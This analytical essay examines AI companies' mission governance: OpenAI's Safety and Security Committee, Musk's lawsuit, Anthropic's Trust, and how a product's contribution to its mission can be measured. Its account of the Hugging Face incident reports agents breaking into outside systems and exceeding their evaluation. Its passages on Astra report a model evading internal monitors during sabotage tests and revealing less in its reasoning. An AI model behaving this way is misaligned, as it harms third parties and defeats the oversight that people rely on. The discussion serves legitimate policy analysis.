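The agreement also bears on the dispute about whether a mission concerning AGI covers systems that fall short of it. The SSC can halt "models or AI systems", and its chair receives information on the safety of both AI and AGI. At least in safety decisions, OpenAI's directors therefore can't rely on a literal reading to set the mission aside when a dangerous model isn't AGI yet.

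### What directors may count

The rule in term 8 is strict about shareholders' interests, but it lets directors consider money that would serve the mission. Suppose a model would earn $3 billion and carries a small risk of helping criminals. A director may not vote to release it because shareholders would like the $3 billion. But a director who believes the money would fund safety research, and so make AGI more likely to benefit everyone, has a reason that concerns the mission. The argument that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first also concerns the mission. A board could therefore make every argument for speed without appealing to shareholders' profits.

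The rule still has an effect, because a director who justifies a release by the money it would bring in has to explain how that money would serve the mission. The director then has to answer the earlier objections that the product might not make a surplus, or that the surplus might go to something other than the mission. Under balancing, directors don't have to answer these objections, because profit for shareholders is a legitimate aim in itself.

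Term 11 also favours caution. The committee can stop the release of a model that has passed its risk thresholds, but the agreement gives it no power to release one that has failed them. When members are unsure whether a release would serve the mission, they can ask for more safeguards.

### Where safety and security end

The law requires OpenAI's directors to judge a dangerous model by the mission alone, but for an ordinary commercial product they must balance the mission against other interests. Many products fall between these two categories, and OpenAI has not published the boundary. The committee's powers come from a written resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the company, neither of which is public. Nearly a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose the wording.

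Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, interprets safety broadly. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, that the committee was "not just talking about existential threats". Its work ranges from preventing the use of AI to design weapons of mass destruction to making sure that chatbots don't damage users' mental health. Under that interpretation, the update that made ChatGPT flatter people would be judged by the mission alone, even though nobody at OpenAI thought it was dangerous when they released it.

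The agreement's wording is slightly circular, because the issues on which only the mission counts include every action and decision SSC members take as members. So the committee might bring a doubtful case under the stricter rule simply by taking it up. The company could reply that the committee had exceeded its remit, and without the documents an outsider can't tell who would be right.

Some decisions seem to fall outside the rule. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's interests and the public's can also conflict. It has since asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract is clearly commercial, but it also clearly raises the safety question of what a model may do in a war.

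One product can also raise both kinds of question. On Kolter's reading, it was a safety question whether strangers could use the Sora app to put a woman's face in a fake video. It was not a safety question whether a feed of joke videos was worth anyone's time, so OpenAI's directors could weigh that against revenue like any other business decision. Many of Sora's critics invoked the mission mainly to complain that the app was trivial, and the mission has the least legal force on that question.

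The mission could still apply indirectly to a trivial product. The nonprofit's directors choose the company's directors, and they must use that power to further the mission. If the company spent its time on products that ruined its chances of making AGI go well, the nonprofit's directors might have a duty to replace its board. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if they didn't. But this would take a pattern of decisions, not a single trivial app.

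### The committee's record

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI made it an independent committee under Kolter. Company leaders were to brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns.

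The committee has used that power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and he said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, called this encouraging and rated the company compliant with term 11.

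But Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what would show how the mission works as a standard. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it wanted OpenAI to fix. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what the company would have done anyway. A delay that made OpenAI miss a profitable launch would be much better evidence of respect than one that gave its engineers time they already needed.

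The committee is also small for its task. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of a body that can veto the company's models. But he had been asked about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal powers.

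Under term 13, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so a lack of staff for the SSC may be the nonprofit's own choice. No term sets a staff for the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, overstates what OpenAI promised when it asserts that the nonprofit must properly staff the SSC.

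In September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano is a safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. The foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter are therefore the two directors who serve the nonprofit alone, which is the number term 14 requires. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven directors and calls two the bare minimum. The other nine also serve on the company's board, so they owe a duty to the mission as nonprofit directors but must balance it against profit as company directors.

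The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. It owns a stake and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the SSC. The nonprofit would presumably spend the money on good causes, so a director could see the reward as serving the mission, which makes the bias harder to notice and perhaps harder to resist.

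Shareholders can also dismiss members of the company's board by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. While the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, removing a director it wants to keep would take the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. That is good protection for a director who puts safety first, but it will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's portion shrinks.

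### The Hugging Face incident

The new arrangement faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The SSC's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it includes decisions about such evaluations.

Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. In its account, which draws on the company's own technical report, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Roughly 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. The critics rate the company "potentially noncompliant" with the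 rule that only the mission counts.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some of its training and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about the products, but it reflects badly on the laboratory, where the company had left those safeguards off. The SSC was to oversee OpenAI's investigation.

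The critics have strong evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't quite show a breach of term 8. That term governs what directors consider, and the people who let the tests continue were employees. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that the directors made a decision about safety and considered shareholders' interests in making it. If nobody told them about the warnings, they may not have made a decision. Directors can also fail in their duties by ignoring warning signs, but courts set a high bar for that, and it isn't public whether the SSC knew of the earlier trouble. A rule about motives is hard to enforce from outside. As a remedy, Not For Private Gain had suggested in 2025 that the attorneys general require the committee to give written reasons at the time of each important decision.

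California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of deception about safety and of public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole public shares (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

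Bonta, who negotiated the agreement, said when he announced it that its concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Yet a state could bring claims of deception and public nuisance against a company with no mission. Alabama's attorney general took a similar route in August, when he began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

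### The release of Astra

OpenAI had to decide whether to release Astra only weeks after the incident. Astra was not involved, but it was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that was involved. In August, OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September.

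OpenAI is unlikely to meet a clearer case for the mission-only rule. Defenders could use Astra's hacking skills to find and repair software flaws, and criminals could use them to attack hospitals, so the directors had to judge what would benefit humanity without considering shareholders' interests.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra mostly with evidence that it behaved better than its predecessor. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task, and said this monitoring uses significant computing power.

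OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had seen this mainly under instruction, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. Both points are fair, but Astra's better behaviour in tests is harder to trust because people rely on monitoring to find out whether such behaviour is real.

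Not For Private Gain had raised this before the launch. It cited a rumour that OpenAI had used a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but weakened monitoring, and argued that such a trade would be hard to justify after Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed that monitoring was weaker, but not that it had traded monitoring for those gains. If the rumour were true, whether the decision was lawful under term 8 would depend on the reason for it, even though the model and its risk would be the same. Directors could accept the trade so that more people could afford the model, since spreading AI's benefits is part of the mission, but not to improve the company's profit margin.

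OpenAI publicly defended the release under its Preparedness Framework, judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under term 11, the SSC may ask for more than that. It might have asked whether the world would be better prepared if defenders had Astra for three months before everyone else. Perhaps it did, but neither of the posts in which OpenAI explained the decision mentions the committee. Christiano wasn't yet a member, as he joined six days after the launch. OpenAI delayed the model and spent heavily on protections, so critics can't say that it ignored the mission, but its defenders can't show that anyone judged the release by the mission rather than by the framework.

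### Musk's lawsuit

A court came close to ruling on OpenAI's mission in spring 2026. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. His claims included breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else).

At the trial, Musk's side compared OpenAI to a museum with a shop, which may earn money for the museum but may not take its paintings and sell them. The comparison suits a dispute about control, because a museum can sell souvenirs without betraying its purpose, and on Musk's own argument OpenAI could have had a profitable business so long as the business served the charity. He objected to the business taking over the charity's most valuable assets.

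The museum shop comparison is therefore of little use for criticizing a particular product. A tea towel sold in the shop doesn't need artistic merit, and whether it teaches visitors anything about art would matter only under the tax rule on related business. A shop could also sell only excellent art books and still strip the museum of its assets. If Musk had won, the court would have decided who may own and profit from OpenAI's technology, without having to judge Sora or any other release.

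OpenAI won the case because the jury found, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Time limits exist because memories fade and people need to rely on settled arrangements, so a late claim can fail whether or not it is true.

A successful appeal on the time limit would only reopen that question. The verdict also rested on Musk's delay, so it doesn't settle what an attorney general could do. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition relied on evidence coming out in court when it asked Bonta to revisit the deal, in a request that the Economic Security Project published during the trial. The coalition had a point, since a charity is still bound by its purpose after a donor misses a deadline.

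### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. Its stated purpose covers every Claude model, but no rule makes that purpose decisive for any kind of release. Anthropic has never been a charity, and its directors balance the purpose against shareholders' interests when they consider a dangerous model, just as they do when they set a price. No attorney general represents humanity, and no outsider has an enforceable contract with Anthropic like the one California has with OpenAI.

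Instead, Anthropic relies on who its directors are. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The share of directors they choose was to grow over time to a majority. The idea is that directors who owe their seats to the Trust will give the public benefit more weight when they balance it against other interests, which the law allows but doesn't require.

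The two designs could fail in different ways. OpenAI's directors have a strict rule for safety decisions, but most of them also serve on the company's board, where profit is a legitimate concern. Anthropic's trustees choose directors without having money at stake, but those directors work under a loose rule. Unlike the SSC, whose main power is over models, the Trust mainly has power over people. If Anthropic's board were about to release something reckless, the trustees could change the board, but that might come too late to stop the release. As Anthropic first described the Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could also alter its powers without the trustees' consent.

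In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that it may put its mission before their profits. The warning makes it harder for investors who read it before buying to complain that they weren't told. It also helps directors defend a decision to hold back a profitable model, as they did with Mythos Preview. But it does not commit Anthropic to giving up profit. If Anthropic needed revenue and released a model that its own safety staff opposed, a shareholder could sue only by arguing that the directors had failed to balance profit against the mission at all, or had balanced them absurdly. A customer who had believed the same filing would have no claim under that rule.

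A listing would at least let more people bring such a case. Under the $2 million threshold, a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could buy enough shares to challenge a release as contrary to the public benefit. A fund that thought Anthropic was too cautious could also sue. The same lenient test would apply in both cases, and the directors would probably win.

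## How a product's contribution to a mission can be measured

The law is unlikely to settle whether a particular product served its developer's mission, so someone would have to measure the product's contribution. Charities have faced this problem for decades because, unlike a restaurant that nobody likes, a charity that achieves nothing can keep raising money for years.

### What charities learned

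Evaluators usually describe a charity's work as a chain of inputs, outputs, outcomes and impact. A charity that fights malaria uses inputs, such as money and staff, to produce outputs, such as 10,000 mosquito nets. Outcomes are changes for the people who receive the nets, such as fewer sick children. Impact is a lasting change in a whole population, such as fewer child deaths across the region. Results later in the chain matter more, but it is harder to know who caused them. The charity can count its nets, but child deaths might also fall because of a dry summer or a new clinic.

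The Nature Conservancy, an American charity that protects land to save plants and animals, used to judge itself by the money it raised and the acres it protected, or "bucks and acres". Its president, John Sawhill, and his colleague David Williamson explained in *Mission Impossible?* (2001) that it stopped relying on these measures because both could rise while species kept disappearing. A charity can buy a marsh and still lose the turtles in it if a farm upstream takes the water. The Conservancy began to measure whether it had the resources it needed, whether it was doing what it had planned, and whether the species and habitats were surviving. An early version of this system had close to a hundred measures, far too many for its staff to keep up with.

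An AI developer can measure its revenue and number of users, but neither figure shows whether a product advances its mission. A user count, for example, includes both people whose conversations helped them and people whose conversations fed a delusion.

Sawhill and Williamson suggested three ways for an organisation with a grand mission to measure its progress. It can define the mission narrowly enough to measure directly, pay for research into whether its work has the effects it hopes for, or set small, concrete goals that would imply success on a larger scale. OpenAI would find it hard to narrow its mission because it needs the nonprofit's approval to change the wording. A narrower mission might also leave out what people care about most. But any developer can use the other two methods.

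In *What Impact?* (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim and V. Kasturi Rangan argued that many organisations shouldn't try to measure their impact on society. They held that an organisation should answer for results it can control and attribute to itself, while funders, who support many organisations at once, are better placed to study the wider impact. By this reasoning, an ambulance service should answer for how quickly it reaches patients, not for the city's death rate.

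This advice is sensible for a soup kitchen, which can't end poverty on its own. It is a little too lenient for companies that chose missions about all of humanity and cite them when they hire staff and raise money. Still, critics can use it to judge a single product. OpenAI alone decided whether to test the April 2025 update for flattery, so it can't blame outside circumstances for failing to do so. A developer also controls who gets a new model first and how quickly it responds to reports of harm. Critics can judge all of this soon after a launch, regardless of what happens with AGI.

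### What Anthropic counts as progress

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She promises a public report every year, which is more than the law requires of a PBC, and says that this one sets out how Anthropic defines success. Anthropic describes success under each of the report's five pillars in a sentence, and it is fairly easy to think of events that would count against each:

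| Pillar | What success would mean | An event that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the technical problems of safety | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms | A model causes such a harm |
| Making safety a universal practice | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | A large developer gives up safety testing and no regulator acts |
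| Strengthening democracy and stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | An authoritarian state takes the lead |
| Expanding prosperity | Unprecedented growth lets every person pursue a good life | The economy grows but most people are no better off |
| Sharing the benefits | AI's benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | Poor countries get very little |

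Only the first pillar is mainly about what a developer's own models do, and one bad release could be enough to fail it. The third depends mostly on other actors. Democracies could keep their lead because of Google and OpenAI even if Anthropic closed, or lose it even if Anthropic did everything well. Amodei partly concedes this when she writes that Anthropic has direct control over some outcomes but can achieve others only with partners. The pillars can also conflict. Releasing a model early might help democracies stay ahead but leave less time to make the model safe, and the wording of the pillars doesn't establish which should take priority.

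Amodei's evidence in the foreword is more specific, but most of it consists of outputs. She reports that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That number is closer to an output than an outcome, because what matters is whether attackers can still use the flaws, and they can until someone fixes them.

The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a full day. The time saved may well have helped, because people fighting an epidemic need to know where it is spreading, but the outcome to measure would be fewer infections.

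In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that over 6,000 women had visited the clinics during pregnancy, but health workers had attended only 1,762 births. These figures describe what happened to people, but they measure the problem rather than Claude's effect on it, and some of the women may not have given birth yet. The team is investigating the gap. If it acts on what it learns and health workers attend twice as many births next year, that increase will be an outcome, and most of the credit will belong to the health workers.

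Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A worker in Colombia replied that, because of Claude, they could cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. This is a real benefit to one person, but people who use Claude are more likely to be pleased with it than those who gave up on it or lost work because of it.

Even if all these benefits were outcomes, they would be little help in judging any particular release, because Amodei credits them to Claude in general and not to one version. Judging a new model's contribution would require knowing what it did for the clinics that the previous model could not. If the previous model could already build the dashboards, they are not a reason to have released the new one.

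The money Anthropic gives away is easier to count. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund for the public benefit, subject to stockholders' approval. That figure measures an input rather than the resulting benefit. Anthropic adds that most of its work for the mission happens inside the company, through activities that also have commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits. It is therefore hard to say how much of a university's discounted subscription is a gift and how much is marketing.

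#### A goal that Anthropic could have missed

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a better example of measurement. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of using its own methods to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027, explained how it would make the comparison, and said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it announced that it had completed the goal early, after comparing an automated system with the results of rewards it had offered between April and September.

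This is the kind of small goal that Sawhill and Williamson had in mind, and it works as a stage test for a safeguard. Anthropic had control over the result, and any failure to meet the target would have been public. However, Anthropic assessed its own work, and the contests it used for comparison concerned only biological weapons.

The result is still an output, since it shows that Anthropic can find holes in its safeguards, not that fewer people have tried to make a weapon. But for rare disasters, an output may be a better measure than an outcome. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of helping someone carry out a biological attack, and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. In most years neither will have helped with an attack, so their outcomes will look identical, and the tests they ran beforehand will be more informative.

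#### The Trust as a check

The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They should therefore find it easier than the company's managers to write something unwelcome, but they have limited power to act on it. Ortutay (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers, and launching a product is often an everyday decision.

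Sarah Kreps, who tested whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news, told Ortutay of a more basic worry, that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Anthropic wrote its own five definitions of success, or pillars, and someone who thinks AI should advance more slowly probably wouldn't have chosen unprecedented economic growth as one of them. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly, so next year Anthropic could also report how much revenue it gave up by delaying or refusing releases, and why.

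### OpenAI's annual report

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish annual reports on the mission, and by September 2026 it had not yet published any. The first report was due around the end of October. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page had announcements about health data and forecasts for small farmers, but no report on the mission.

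The agreement doesn't prescribe any measures, so OpenAI will have to choose some. Ebrahim notes in Claims Journal that the board of a PBC decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. OpenAI's board could report the number of people using ChatGPT, or its models' scores on difficult tests. Not For Private Gain gives a good reason to be wary of the scores. OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. A more capable model would by definition be progress toward building AGI, but it advances the actual mission only if its abilities make a good outcome more likely.

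Even generous grants from OpenAI's foundation would not show that OpenAI's products serve the mission, just as the New York law school's scholarships were not evidence that its macaroni was good. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain approves of the causes but calculates that this is less than 1% of the foundation's stake, which is worth about $200 billion. A private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. Both figures measure how much is spent, not what the spending achieves.

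Not For Private Gain lists eight topics for the report, including when the SSC has delayed a release, what money and staff it has, how OpenAI kept it informed about safety incidents, and how OpenAI would carry out its stop-and-assist pledge. Ebrahim and Rangan would presumably approve, since OpenAI controls all of these and could cover them in a few pages. The group also asks for specific numbers on support for the committee, so that people can track them from year to year. But OpenAI could cover all eight topics fully without saying whether any product had improved anyone's life.

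Judging by its name, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team might have helped to measure what a product contributes to the mission. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, which Joshua Achiam led, according to a Platformer report that Ebrahim cites in Claims Journal. Other teams may now share its work, but it is harder to know whom to ask. The SSC is responsible for considering the mission when a release raises safety questions, but no body with a public remit is responsible for doing so for a shopping feature or a video feed.

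### What outside assessors grade

For the September update from Not For Private Gain, lawyers and campaigners at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology checked OpenAI against 20 of its commitments to the attorneys general. They found it compliant with five and "potentially noncompliant" with three. The most common verdict, on eight, was "presumed compliant", usually because they knew of no breach and had little evidence either way. For example, nothing is public about how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general.

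Only one of the 20 commitments is mainly about how products treat their users. OpenAI agreed to go on reducing risks to teenagers and others, and the group rated it "partially compliant", citing both the steps it has taken and lawsuits alleging that they are inadequate. The other commitments concern matters such as who sits on which board and what directors may consider. So the update assesses governance, and a company could pass or fail it regardless of how good its products are.

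*OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, also takes its criteria from the law and the California agreement. Its makers had complained in a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general about the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Part of the evidence is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director hold shares. That is a serious matter for a charity, but it has little to do with the quality of ChatGPT.

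The card also contains mistakes that favour its makers' case. They describe OpenAI's mission as ensuring that "AI" benefits humanity, when the mission refers to AGI. Their wording skips the argument over whether the mission covers today's products. They also accuse OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of these, the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, closed in 2024, before the restructuring. Further down the card, the makers themselves spread the four closures over roughly two years.

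The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, compares several developers in its AI Safety Index. In the 2025 editions, a panel of independent experts gave each company letter grades in six areas, including governance, safety frameworks and current harms. The grade for current harms comes closest to a measure of products because it reflects how released models behave. The panel grades safety by its own standards rather than by each company's mission, so a developer can't improve its grade by promising less.

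OpenAI has also begun to let outside assessors work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. They should learn things that can't be learned from public documents. But they will evaluate whether models behave well, and a well-behaved model can still power a product that does not advance the mission.

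Together, these assessors look at how OpenAI makes decisions and how its models behave. Judging a single product's contribution requires following it from the developer's claim about it to what happened afterwards.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is a good product to examine because OpenAI explicitly tied it to its mission. In January 2026, some weeks before it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI published five principles for them. The first, which it called "mission alignment", was that its pursuit of advertising would always support the mission and make AI more accessible.

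This combines two claims. The first is that advertising pays for work on AGI, which is the same argument Altman made for Sora. The second is that it lets more people use a good chatbot without paying, or with fewer limits. The second claim is more interesting because it would hold even if OpenAI spent nothing on research. OpenAI has made wide access a large part of its plans, and says it wants to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

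OpenAI deserves credit for stating the link between advertising and its mission before the launch, because a developer that waits until a product succeeds can choose whichever justification fits. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI changed its position openly and gave reasons that others could examine.

It did less well at saying what would count as failure:

| Principle | What would show OpenAI breaking it | How to check |
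|---|---|---|
| *Mission alignment*: advertising supports the mission and wider access | Nothing definite | No obvious way |
| *Answer independence*: advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers | Answers favour advertisers | Ask the same questions with and without advertisements |
| *Conversation privacy*: advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data | An advertiser receives either | Audit what OpenAI sends to advertisers |
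| *Choice and control*: users can turn off personalisation, and a version without advertisements always exists | Either option disappears | Look at the settings and the price list |
| *Long-term value*: OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent, and puts users' trust before revenue | OpenAI adopts a change because it keeps people chatting | Read internal records of product decisions |

The principle about the mission is the only one of the five that OpenAI could break with almost no chance of being caught. The other four are ordinary promises to customers, most of which a company outside AI could also make.

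Some effects would be easy to test. If ChatGPT recommends a certain brand of running shoe in 10% of answers about running shoes, an investigator would need about 15,000 answers with advertising and 15,000 without to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 11% when the brand advertises. A small team with a computer could do this in a few days. By comparison, detecting a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance that the mission succeeds would require observing millions of histories.

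#### What happened, and what would have happened anyway

The first step is to find out how much money OpenAI's advertising has brought in after its own costs. The audited accounts that became public in June 2026 don't include this figure, because they end in December 2025, before the first advertisement. A surplus of $1 billion a year would be useful, but it would have paid for only about 19 days of OpenAI's research and development in 2025. Without the actual figure, neither the company nor its critics can show how much advertising contributes to research.

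The number of people a product reaches is an output, and it can overstate the product's contribution to a mission because some of those people would have had access to AI without it. Suppose 100 million people see advertisements in ChatGPT, and OpenAI counts them all as people to whom advertising has brought AI. If 90 million of them would have had the same free service anyway, paid for by investors and subscribers, advertising has made a difference to 10 million. If 7 million of those would otherwise have used a rival's free chatbot, advertising's contribution is the 3 million who would otherwise have had no access to AI. These numbers are invented, and the true ones might be much better for OpenAI, especially in countries where few people can afford a subscription.

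OpenAI could learn a lot about how advertisements affect users, because a software company can run experiments that most charities couldn't afford. It could choose a million users at random, show them no advertisements for six months, and compare them with a million who see advertisements as usual. It might ask both groups whether they trust ChatGPT's answers, whether they have bought things they regret, and whether they still bring personal problems to ChatGPT. OpenAI's principles don't commit it to doing this or to publishing the results. It would also have to avoid repeating its mistake of April 2025, when it took users' approval as evidence that a model was good for them.

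Even a careful experiment would miss the effect that worries Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week the tests began. In her essay, she expects the first advertisements to follow the principles but fears that later ones won't, because advertising gives the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. If OpenAI came to depend on the income and trained its next model to keep people talking a little longer, users with and without advertisements would get the same model. The experiment would show no difference between the groups, even though both were worse off. To detect the effect, somebody would have to compare models over the years or see the records of why OpenAI trained them as it did.

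What OpenAI would have done without advertising is partly guesswork. It might have put tighter limits on free use, raised its prices or asked investors for more. Hitzig suggests charging slightly more to businesses that use AI in place of employees, and spending the money on free access for everyone else. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements out of Claude, and by the third quarter its revenue covered nearly all its costs. This shows that an AI developer can pay for research without advertising, but not that OpenAI could have served its far larger number of free users the same way. A defender could reasonably say that advertising is a small drawback if it keeps ChatGPT open to people who can't pay.

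It is also unclear who would check any of this. The topics that Not For Private Gain proposes for OpenAI's annual report don't include advertising, and the assessors working inside OpenAI are there to study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The SSC could examine advertisements if they affected users' mental health, but whether they widen access would probably fall outside safety and security. The annual report is the natural place for OpenAI to publish the surplus from advertising, an estimate of how many people have access because of it, and the results for users who saw no advertisements. OpenAI has the data for the first and could produce the other two within a year.
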